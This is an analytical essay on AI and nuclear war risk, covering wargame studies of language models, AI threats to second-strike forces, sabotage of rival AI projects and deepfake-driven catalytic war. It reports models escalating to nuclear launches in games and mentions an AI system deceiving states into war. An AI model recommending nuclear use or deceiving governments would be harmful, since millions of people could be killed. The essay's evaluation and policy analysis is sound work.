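| Benchmark questions on crises | Less than 0.01% of answers |
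| Board game in English | 100% of answers |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because a model had many chances to use a nuclear weapon in the tournament but only one in each benchmark question and in the board game. The extra chances could explain part of the gap between the tournament and the benchmark, but not the gap between the benchmark and the board game.

A better explanation is that the games reward nuclear use. In Payne's tournament, the side that takes the more forceful action gains territory, and territory decides the winner. An all-out attack counts as mutual destruction only if both sides launch in the same turn, so a country that attacks alone can destroy its opponent's cities and win. In Touchent's game, a launch carries no penalty. GPT-5.2 wrote, in a Japanese explanation of one of its launches, that the rules allowed no retaliation and set no penalty for the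 attack. Launching to win such a game shows that a model can apply the rules, but the same model might give quite different advice to a government whose own cities were at risk.

The rules also help to explain why no model made concessions, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". A concession gave up territory, and most of the briefings warned that backing down would be disastrous. Still, the rules did not force the models to escalate. GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself under the same rules without using a nuclear weapon, while Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use by turn 4. These results are decent evidence that the models differed from one another, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous any of them would be outside the tournament.

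Role-play makes the results even harder to interpret. Payne's briefing describes one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and fond of dramatic gestures. Payne calls Gemini "the madman" for its erratic play, but according to a footnote, one of the quotations he uses to illustrate that style came from Claude playing the same leader. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. That is a good reason to think the roles don't explain the differences between models, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave without a character to play.

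It is similarly unclear whether deadlines caused GPT-5.2's change in behavior, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios, some of them much more frightening. In one, survival required "decisive nuclear action", and in another, the enemy planned to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. The benchmark's alarming sentences shifted GPT-5.2's results by only four points, so frightening words alone probably don't explain the change. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would show whether the deadline matters.

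Only one of the five studies, by Lamparth and colleagues, also had people play the same game. Payne calls the tournament's rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but those standards come from Cold War leaders, who were not playing a game for points. Experienced officers might also use nuclear weapons freely if they played under Payne's rules.

The models in the 2024 studies are long out of date, and developers have since released successors to those in Payne's tournament. Newer models may be better advisers, but that isn't a safe assumption, because the more capable models in Lamparth and colleagues' game behaved less like the experts.

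Small changes in a prompt can change a model's advice, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to models that advise in real crises. It appeared in studies with very different designs, including the benchmark, which did not reward winning. An officer who consults a model during a crisis will naturally mention a deadline, the stakes and the government's goals, without knowing how much each affects the answer. The models' readiness to recommend nuclear threats may matter too. Governments are far more likely to follow advice to threaten a nuclear strike than advice to launch one, and a threat can start the escalation that everyone wanted to avoid.

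### What a fair test would measure

A fair test of a decision-support tool would measure what people decide after using it. Researchers could give the same crises to three groups of officers, one without AI, one with the tool and one with a brief from a human analyst, and compare how often each group recommended an alert, a threat or a strike and how many errors it caught. A tool that suggests a nuclear threat in 20 percent of crises does little harm if officers reject the bad suggestions, while one that does so in 2 percent could do great harm if automation bias leads them to accept every suggestion. None of the five studies measured this, although Jensen and colleagues call for research on it and for collecting experts' answers to their scenarios.

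The tasks should be the ones the tool would really do, such as summarizing reports, estimating an opponent's intentions and drafting options. Some of the reports should be false, like the one about the Chinese ship, to see whether the tool repeats the error or flags it. The tool should also be free to ask for more information or propose an option not on the list. When Jensen and colleagues let models answer "none of the above" in a small sample, the models chose it in 19 percent of crisis answers, often to combine options or attach conditions.

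The test should include some crises that call for restraint and others that call for a firm response. If every case were a false alarm, a tool that always advised doing nothing would get a perfect score. Researchers could use past crises, whose outcomes are known, but they would have to disguise them because the models' training data probably includes accounts of the originals.

The military would also need to test the complete system, including the instructions, documents and software its officers use, because any of these could change the advice. Testers should run each case many times, varying the wording, the order of the options, the countries and the deadline. They should report the worst results as well as the average, because a single terrible recommendation could outweigh many sensible ones.

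Rare failures take a lot of testing to find. If a tool recommends a nuclear strike in one run out of 1,000, a test with 30 runs will miss it 97 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched in 30 runs in Japanese with Alpha far ahead, but its true launch rate in that setting could still be as high as about 10 percent. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a launch.

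A computer can run 3,000 simulations quickly, but trials with officers take months to organize, and their results apply only to the version of the model tested. If the Pentagon used language models for nuclear advice, it would have to either relax its 30-day target for putting new models into service or rely on trials of a model it had already replaced.

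## When AI makes striking first look safer than waiting

Even without advising anyone, AI could push a country toward nuclear war by making its leaders doubt that their weapons would survive an attack. They would then have a reason to attack first, or to prepare to launch at the first alarm, instead of waiting to find out whether a warning is real.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that an attacker could take away an enemy's second strike in three ways. It could destroy every enemy weapon at once (a "splendid first strike"), cut the enemy's leaders off from their forces, or shoot down the missiles that survive. AI might help with all three.

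### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks almost all radar, so navies mostly hunt submarines by sound. Nuclear-powered submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater (Stefanick 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*). AI might combine sonar with data from magnetic sensors and with satellite radar images of the faint wakes submarines leave on the surface, and pick out signals that people would miss. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine it found.

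China is trying to build a network like this. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) describes five layers of its "Transparent Ocean" program: seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software to merge their data. The program is still in research and prototyping. Horowitz doubts the ocean will become fully transparent, but thinks the network could in time threaten American submarines near China. Those are mainly attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines. American missile submarines can stay far away from China.

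Asia Times reports that Chinese articles claim such a network could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 percent. Two analysts at RUSI, a British defense institute, reply that this would take many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on each target's signature. Even 5 percent might not be low enough. If ten submarines were at sea and each had an independent 5 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be about 40 percent. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who was interviewed with Lalwani, says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

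Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. American ones have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean, so an enemy would struggle even to begin searching for them. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect, but they stay close to home, where ships, aircraft and mines can protect them. Sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than across an ocean, so new technology should help the defender first. The number of American attack submarines that could hunt them also fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

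*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. Sanchez expects only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without making a sound, to improve submarine detection, and only gradually. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues the opposite, citing research showing that satellite radar can detect a moving submarine's wake in certain conditions. Pimpale adds that lasers in orbit could find even a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 meters in clear weather.

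But an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, whatever the weather. Pimpale concedes that only underwater drones could track submarines continuously, and these still have trouble operating on their own. Sanchez's conclusion is better supported, at least for known sensors, but it would not hold if AI-driven research led to a new way to detect submarines.

### Finding mobile launchers

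Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which move often and hide in tunnels or under netting. These trucks are easier for AI to find than submarines, because satellites can photograph them and developers can train software on the many pictures taken at parades in Beijing. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can analyze.

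An attacker that doesn't know a truck-mounted launcher's exact position could bombard the whole area the launcher could have reached. If the launcher can drive at 40 kilometers an hour in any direction, that area is about 140 square kilometers ten minutes after its last satellite sighting and about 1,250 after half an hour. If one warhead destroyed any launcher within 30 square kilometers, the attacker would need five warheads after ten minutes and 42 after half an hour.

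The same arithmetic can help the defender, because a launcher that drove twice as fast would quadruple the area. Defenders can also cover roads with netting, build decoys or, in a crisis, attack the satellites. Darkness and cloud would no longer hide launchers from the large constellation of radar satellites that Pimpale expects, but decoys might still work, and AI could improve them. The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the US military use AI for deception. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) concludes that the technologies that could expose mobile weapons might also help them survive.

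Mobile launchers are probably the weapons AI threatens most. Destroying them would not disarm Russia or China, which also have submarines and silos, but it would make both countries depend more heavily on those. Unlike a new network of seabed sensors, which is hard to hide, a big improvement in how a rival analyzes pictures it already collects could make the launchers easier to find without either country noticing.

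### Breaking into command systems

The threat AI poses to an enemy's command system is harder to judge because governments keep the weaknesses and defenses of these systems secret. Pimpale thinks outright hacking of launch-on-warning systems is unlikely. But AI can find software flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos model has shown, and an attacker might use them to delay a response or make officers doubt their screens. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, mainly because even a short delay would give an attacker more time to hit submarines and launchers.

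The political scientist James Fearon answers that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks (chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). States also keep backup links that use different software and frequencies, and some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground. Even cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a strike if Britain has been destroyed, and Russia may still have Perimeter.

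An attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery. If the other side found an intruder in its nuclear command system during a crisis, it might conclude that an attack was about to begin, even if the intruder was only spying.

### Shooting down the survivors

A missile defense system would have to track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them all within half an hour. AI could help predict their paths and tell real warheads from decoys. But the software would need reliable data on decoys, which an opponent has strong reasons to hide or falsify. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

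Pimpale's argument is mainly about the cost of missile defense. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defense. Pimpale predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold for the country that leads in AI. In the example, interceptors then cost $100,000 each, and stopping a missile costs less than building one.

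That example requires a hundredfold fall in price. A tenfold fall would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile. Even a tenfold fall looks optimistic. Pimpale gives figures for two rocket companies, where production accounts for 31 to 51 percent of spending and the rest goes to research, development and office work. If AI eliminated all the non-production costs, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects large savings in production, since an instrument that helps a satellite orient itself can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

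A country facing a perfect shield could still deliver its weapons some other way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. Building the shield would also take years, and rivals could see it happening, which would give them time to respond.

### Fear of being second

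Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that AI will soon make a perfect first strike possible, but some military planners would value an imperfect one. American policy has long included "damage limitation", the idea that it is worth being able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Most academic specialists reply that the remaining weapons would still do unbearable damage, and that threatening an enemy's arsenal only makes the enemy more dangerous.

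AI could make striking first look safer than waiting even if some enemy weapons would survive the strike. Suppose a country would lose 100 units if it were struck first and 80 if it struck first, because many enemy weapons would survive and hit back. If neither side attacked, it would lose nothing. Its expected loss from waiting is 100 multiplied by the chance that the enemy will attack, while its loss from striking first is 80 whatever the enemy had planned. Striking first therefore gives the smaller expected loss only if the enemy's chance of attacking exceeds 80 percent. If AI finds enough enemy weapons to reduce the loss from striking first to 30, the threshold falls to 30 percent.

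| Chance that the enemy will attack | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice if striking first costs 80 | Cheaper choice if striking first costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Wait | Wait |
| 40% | 40 | Wait | Strike |
| 90% | 90 | Strike | Strike |

If both countries have the same technology, each knows that the other faces the same calculation. Suppose each thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other already plans to attack. That is below the 30 percent threshold, so both should wait. But each leader may then reason that even if the other side has no such plan, there is a 10 percent chance that it will strike out of fear. This raises the total chance of an attack to 32.5 percent, and striking first now has lower expected losses than waiting for both countries. If the threshold were still 80 percent, the extra fear would make no difference. Schelling called this problem the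 reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Real leaders would also weigh the deaths they would cause, and they have choices besides striking and waiting. But the losses in the sum are estimates, so a false belief can affect a decision as much as a true one. Suppose a country wrongly believes that its rival's AI can find nearly all of the country's weapons. Its loss from striking first is still 80, so it may not attack, but it could scatter its launchers, prepare to launch on warning or let junior commanders fire without orders. The rival might easily mistake these steps for preparations to attack.

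Nobody can rehearse an attack on every enemy submarine, launcher and silo. This should make an attacker hesitate, because it needs to be almost certain of success, but it does little to reassure the defender, who can't prove that the attack would fail. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts at workshops held by RAND, an American research organization, feared AI could convince countries that their arsenals were vulnerable and lead them to take drastic steps.

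Even if Stefanick and Sanchez are right about submarines, AI could still make nuclear war more likely. Winter-Levy expects second-strike forces to survive, but partly because frightened governments will build more warheads, drive their launchers faster and delegate authority to fire. These measures all cost money and increase mistrust, and some make accidents more likely.

### Attacking a rival's AI project

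A government might also launch a preventive attack, even if it sees no immediate threat, because it expects a rival to use AI to dominate it later. The attack could target the rival's AI industry instead of its missiles.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence based on this motive. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A country that built it and kept control of it might gain the power to dominate the rest, while losing control would put everyone in danger. They argue that either prospect would lead rivals to sabotage the project before it was finished, and that a government expecting this will not try to race ahead. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

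They list increasingly severe steps that a rival could take:

1. Spy on the project's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Secretly degrade the AI's training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail.
3. Openly attack data centers or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. Attack them physically.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the major powers, because data centers are easy to sabotage and above-ground ones cannot be defended from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could make it take three to five times as long to build. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to say in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centers far from cities, allow inspections and agree not to fortify them. They also want countries to get better at cyberattacks on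 AI projects, so that nobody needs to use missiles.

Unlike a nuclear power, which can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, a country relying on MAIM has to act before a rival's AI project succeeds, using intelligence about how close it is. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that the arrival of human-level AI might be neither a single event nor visible to outsiders. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only if it comes early, because once the lead is large enough, the dangerous systems will already exist. A nervous government would therefore feel pressure to attack early, on weak evidence. If it mistook an ordinary commercial project for a dangerous one, or the other side took a cyberattack for the start of a wider war, MAIM could cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent.

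RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game. Both countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the incentives lead them to sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike makes the game less stable. If the model is right, it supports the prediction of sabotage in Hendrycks and colleagues' MAIM argument but weakens their claim that sabotage will keep the peace.

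*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival would gain little by trying. This is almost the opposite of keeping data centers vulnerable. The strategy is appealing because it does not require anyone to judge how close a project is to superintelligence. However, it could still frighten a rival who believes the project must be stopped, and that rival might then attack sooner or with more force.

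### Would the winner rule the world?

A preventive attack is much easier to justify if the country that wins the AI race can dominate everyone else. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the winner's ability to do so depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people.

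If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world, because the losers can still destroy its cities. But it might do much better in proxy wars and regional disputes, where the losers could not credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib think that if America lost the race, it might be unable to stop China from expanding in the South China Sea but could still defend its own territory.

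If AGI threatens deterrence, countries might take dangerous steps before anyone wins, such as delegating launch authority or building automated retaliation systems. A weaker state could threaten to blow up a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own soil, perhaps causing a nuclear winter, a severe global cooling that would also harm its enemy. Goldstein and Salib do not claim to know which of these futures is more likely. Deterrence could also weaken gradually, leaving a country able to destroy a few enemy cities but no longer sure that this would be enough to deter an attack.

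Fearon thinks deterrence will survive, and that even a country without AGI has many ways to keep its ability to retaliate. He therefore sees no good military reason for panic, an all-out race or a preventive attack. History offers some support, since the United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years after the Second World War and did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy adds that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power and still cannot force it to give way on the issues it cares about most.

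These arguments weaken the case for attacking a rival that might become too powerful, but not the case for attacking one that might lose control of its AI. Fearon says he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems that act on their own. A government that feared a rival losing control of its AI more than it feared domination by that rival could want to stop the project even if its own nuclear weapons were perfectly safe.

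In 2025 Burdette, Karl Mueller and two RAND colleagues examined six ways AI could cause a major war and concluded, in the title of their article, that it "probably won't". Leaders may not share that judgment. According to the editors' summary of his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, regardless of what it can do.

### No stable peace, or failing to find one

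In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two dangers that call for different remedies. The first, "fundamental instability", is that no peaceful arrangement exists that every side would have an interest in keeping. The second, "failure to navigate", is that such an arrangement exists but leaders do not find it or do not trust it in time.

Fundamental instability can arise even when both sides would prefer a deal. Cotton-Barratt draws on Fearon's earlier theory of war, in which one cause is that a country cannot make a believable promise about its future behavior. Suppose two countries are arguing over something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Today each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to each, and a peaceful split of 55 to 45 would be better for both. But if AI will give the first country a 95 percent chance of winning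 next year, the second could then expect to gain only 5 by fighting, less than the damage it would suffer. The first could break the deal and offer nothing. If the second expects this, it does better to fight now, while fighting is still worth 40 to it.

The first country would have to prove that it will still share power next year, which is hard if no one will be able to punish it for cheating. Inspections might help, and Cotton-Barratt hopes that AI systems both sides trust could eventually verify or even enforce agreements, but he expects the danger to come before such systems are ready.

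Cotton-Barratt thinks failure to navigate is probably easier to prevent. If the second country only imagines that its rival is about to pull ahead, good information could stop a war. He wants researchers to explain the strategic situation to governments, and governments to commit early to sharing the power AI brings as well as the wealth. He is less sure about a temporary pause in AI development. A pause would help if leaders used it to reach an understanding, but it could make matters worse if some countries kept working in secret or if progress was even faster afterward.

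Experts also disagree about whether a slower race to AGI would give leaders a clearer view of their rivals. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but a government that fears sabotage has a strong reason to hide its progress.

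## Provoking a war between others by deception

Two countries that each fear the other will strike first might act on evidence they would normally take days to check. A third party that wanted them to fight could fake that evidence. Strategists call the result a catalytic war, after the catalyst that sets off a chemical reaction without being changed by it.

In a catalytic war, the provoker wants two other parties to fight each other. The provoker could be a government, a militant group or, in principle, an AI system. This intent distinguishes catalytic war from similar dangers. When a faulty chip made American screens show numerous Soviet missiles in 1980, nobody meant to alarm anyone. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts on purpose but does not want the war that follows. In ordinary wartime disinformation, a government or its supporters lie to help their own side, often to raise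 morale at home or damage the enemy's. A lie meant to affect morale could still frighten the enemy into escalating, but that would be inadvertent escalation, since the liar did not want it.

### An old fear made cheaper

During the Cold War, strategists such as Herman Kahn considered whether a small or new nuclear power might set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union while staying out of it. The obvious method was to explode a nuclear weapon and let one superpower blame the other. This would have required a weapon, a way to deliver it unseen, and a willingness to accept the aftermath. No such war happened, and many experts came to consider the idea unworkable.

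The political scientist James Johnson revived the idea of catalytic war in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021). Johnson argues that a provoker no longer needs a bomb, because deceiving a country that has one may be enough. A shorter version of the argument, the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, gives three reasons. Leaders receive more data than they can judge, more automated command systems give intruders more ways in, and AI makes convincing forgeries easy to produce. People who are overloaded and frightened also tend to rely on quick intuition.

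Johnson illustrates this with three invented scenarios:

- A militant group attacks the computers of two rival states so that each blames the other, which Johnson calls a "double-sided" attack.
- Someone floods social media with false satellite images of one state's mobile launchers on the move, and its rival strikes first.
- A state hires hackers to plant a deepfake, a realistic fake video or recording made with AI, in another state's intelligence system. It shows a rival's commanders planning a surprise attack.

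In all three, a government that believes the false report attacks immediately. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a frightened government can also question its rival, look for more evidence or raise its alert level. Johnson allows for other endings, in which software exposes the forgery or the accused state privately reassures its rival.

The prediction about forgeries has held up well. In 2022 a widely shared deepfake showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons, but they kept fighting. Erin Dumbacher warns in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) that a deepfake could convince a nuclear-armed leader that an enemy's first strike was under way.

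### What each deception would have to survive

A provoker could try to deceive a government in at least four ways, and each would face different checks. The times in the table are rough estimates based on past crises and missile flight times.

| Deception | Check it would have to defeat | How long it would have to hold |
|---|---|---|
| A forged statement or call from a leader | Contacting the supposed speaker by another route, or asking a third government | Hours, until the target acts |
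| False evidence for analysts, such as images or documents | Comparing it with the state's own satellite photographs, intercepts and agents' reports | Days, while leaders deliberate |
| Corrupted warning data | A second kind of sensor, and command posts that receive sensor data directly | Minutes, and no more than about half an hour, because the missiles never land |
| An attack made to look like another state's | Forensic and intelligence work on who was responsible | Days or weeks, until the victim retaliates |

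Corrupted warning data would leave the least time for checking, but an intruder would probably have to fool satellites and radars at once, in networks that states protect heavily. A fake video is much easier to make, but it has to withstand scrutiny for longer. Unlike an accidental false alarm, such as one caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds, either deception could be timed for a crisis, when officers already half expect an attack.

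A deception could lead to war even if it is exposed before the fighting starts. Suppose forged evidence leads one country to scatter its missile launchers. Its rival sees the launchers on the roads and raises its own alert level, which the first country's satellites detect. Each side now has genuine evidence that the other is preparing for war, so exposing the forgery might not be enough to calm them.

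AI also makes it easier to try many times. If each forgery had a one in 1,000 chance of starting a war, 100 independent attempts would have almost a 10 percent chance. In practice, officials who caught one forgery would look harder at the next. But even failed forgeries take up analysts' time. A commentary republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment...* (2026), points out that analysts have to treat every plausible false lead as potentially meaningful.

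### A hoax call in 2008

The closest real case did not involve AI. On the evening of November 28, 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, a man telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. He claimed to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened military action. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Zardari's staff put the call through without the usual checks, which included consulting the foreign ministry and calling back.

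Pakistan called its prime minister back to the capital and sent a plane to Delhi to fetch its foreign minister. Its air force went on its highest alert for about 24 hours, and fighters patrolled with live ammunition. One security official spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border.

The caller also tried to reach Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, but American checks stopped him. Rice called the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night, and he said he had spoken only to Pakistan's foreign minister, not to Zardari. The foreign minister later confirmed that their talk had been cordial. By late the next evening the crisis was easing.

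The day after breaking the story, Dawn (2008) reported that Pakistan's information minister insisted officials had verified the call. But a diplomat who knew about the exchanges confirmed that it was a hoax, according to a Reuters report carried by RFE/RL. A year later, Dawn named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who had reportedly used a mobile phone in his Karachi prison cell. If that is correct, a third party with a telephone put a nuclear-armed state's air force on alert. His motive is unclear, so this may have been an attempt at catalytic war or a reckless prank.

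American diplomatic cables described in The Hindu's article *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* show that officials can also confirm a hoax by mistake. On December 1 an Indian foreign ministry official told American diplomats that Mukherjee had called Zardari. India's national security adviser contradicted her later that day, and she corrected herself on December 3. The worst was over by then, but if the Americans had asked her on the first night, they might have told Pakistan that the threat was real.

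### Fake news in 2016 and 2025

On December 20, 2016, the website AWD News published a headline that Israel's defense minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent ground troops to Syria (Scroll.in's *Fake news story about Israel threatening Pakistan with nuclear attack irks Islamabad* gives the date). Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too." The story should have made him suspicious because, as Dawn noted, its first paragraph attributed the threat to a former minister. Israel's defense ministry publicly denied the story on December 24.

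The only known effect on policy was Asif's tweet, and there is no sign that either country moved forces. It is unclear whether the website's operators wanted to start a conflict or just attract readers. But the episode shows that a senior official of a nuclear power can answer a forgery with a nuclear warning before anyone has checked it. Pakistan does not recognize Israel, so Asif could not check the story with an Israeli embassy.

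India and Pakistan produced far more false material in May 2025. Militants had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on April 22. India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there on May 7, and the two countries fought until a ceasefire on May 10. Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 social media posts about the fighting for *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*. Most of the false posts reused old footage from other places, and others used clips from video games. AI-made material was less common, but one fake image of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi got 9.6 million views.

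The most convincing deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. A Pakistani digital rights campaigner told the broadcaster ABC, in a report carried by RNZ (2025), that the lip movements were nearly perfect and only the dialect and some mispronounced Urdu words gave it away. The video reached prime-time television debates before fact-checkers exposed it, according to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*.

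Almost all of this was ordinary disinformation. One Indian account with more than 460,000 followers told its readers, "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it." The people who spread these stories wanted their own side to win, and the study contains no evidence of a third party trying to make both sides escalate.

The fakes had little visible effect on military decisions. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary concludes that both governments tried to calibrate their escalation, even if each was sometimes surprised by the other's actions. The Wire's *Armed Forces Diverting Resources to Fight Misinformation Is a Matter of Concern* reports that General Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer, said the armed forces had spent about 15 percent of their time countering false stories. Spending time countering false stories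 is different from being deceived by them. The most alarming rumor, of a radiation leak at a Pakistani nuclear site, came too late to influence the fighting. It spread in a coordinated burst on the night of May 12, two days after the ceasefire.

Official denials may have done more harm than the deepfakes. In Clary's account, Pakistan probably attacked India with drones on the night of May 7 but denied it. When India retaliated the next morning, the Pakistani public saw it as a new, unprovoked attack. Some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that their government should already have hit back.

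The attack that began the crisis also shows the risk of false attribution. India released little evidence connecting Pakistan to the militants, but most governments accepted its conclusion because Pakistan had a long record of supporting such groups. They may well have been right, but a provoker would need much less evidence to frame a state with that reputation than to frame one without it.

### An experiment with military planners

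In late 2025 NATO tested whether a deepfake could mislead experienced military planners. The planners received verified reports that a fictional region posed no imminent threat, along with a fake news video that suggested otherwise. Under time pressure, they ordered military action based on the video. Kyra Rauschenbach describes the experiment in *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*.

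This is more relevant than a survey of the public, but it is weak evidence. Reality Defender, the company that made the fake video and published the account, sells software for detecting deepfakes. Its account does not give the number of participants or describe a comparison group that saw no video. Participants in an exercise may also assume that the organizers included a dramatic video for a reason. Still, the planners apparently set aside accurate information, whereas the commanders in the Chinese ship episode had only the false report.

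### Private channels and reasons to check

A reasonable objection is that no government would start a nuclear war over a video. Leaders have their own intelligence and private ways to contact each other, and a mistake could destroy their country. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) draws on earlier research that found a "mutual confidence" between India and Pakistan. Each expects the other to avoid nuclear escalation, partly because both fear nuclear war.

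The real cases mostly support this objection. The 2008 hoax lasted about a day, and neither the 2016 story nor the deepfakes of 2025 led to any known use of force. The best defenses were also simple. Gavin Wilde argues in *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025) for institutional rather than digital safeguards against deepfakes. In 2008, Zardari's staff could have exposed the hoax by hanging up and calling the Indian foreign ministry on a number they already had, even if the caller had copied Mukherjee's voice perfectly.

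But Zardari's staff had a procedure and skipped it because they were frightened. A private channel may also be slow. On May 10, 2025, Pakistan's military operations chief called his Indian counterpart at 9:15 a.m., but according to India's timeline they did not speak until 1:15 p.m. The delay did no harm in a crisis that had lasted for weeks, but a country with missiles apparently heading toward it could not wait four hours.

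Impersonators can also use channels that officials trust. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to foreign ministers and American politicians (Alabama Daily News). The messages got a few replies (The Cipher Brief, *Deepfake War on Trust*). During the fighting that May, someone apparently hacked a Pakistani government account, so even an official statement could have been false (ISD, *Missiles and misinformation*).

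A denial is also weak evidence by itself, because a government planning an attack would deny it too. Mukherjee's denial was persuasive partly because Pakistan's foreign minister could confirm what he had said. A government that receives a forged attack plan might have nobody on its own side who could confirm the other government's denial.

The objection is therefore strong when leaders have a day or more to decide and can get independent evidence. It is weaker for rivals that hardly talk to each other, and weakest when they are already fighting and think a strike may be minutes away.

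### When leaders stop believing true messages

Officials who learn to distrust what they see and hear are harder to fool, but they may also reject accurate information. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. Bradley said his own staff had played AI pranks so convincing that outsiders probably couldn't have spotted them, Defense One reported in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. A counterintelligence official told the same outlet that "every source of information will become increasingly suspect." Bradley also expects AI agents to attack the data commanders rely on.

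This distrust also helps liars. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* describes the "liar's dividend", the advantage people get from dismissing real evidence as fake. In 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that pictures of large crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were AI-generated. If genuine satellite photographs showed a government preparing for war, that government could also claim they were AI-generated, and its rival's allies might not know whom to believe.

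In a nuclear crisis, a leader's most important message may be a true reassurance to a rival that an explosion was an accident, a missile launch was a test or a threatening video was fake. If the rival thinks the reassurance is a forgery or another lie, it may keep preparing to strike.

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 35 percent chance that a rival is about to attack. A peaceful rival would certainly send a reassurance, while one planning an attack would send a false one half the time. If a reassurance arrives that is definitely from the rival, the leader should lower the estimate to about 21 percent. If someone else could have forged it, and a forgery is equally likely whatever the rival is planning, the leader should lower the estimate by less. If forgeries are so common that a reassurance would arrive either way, the estimate should stay at 35 percent.

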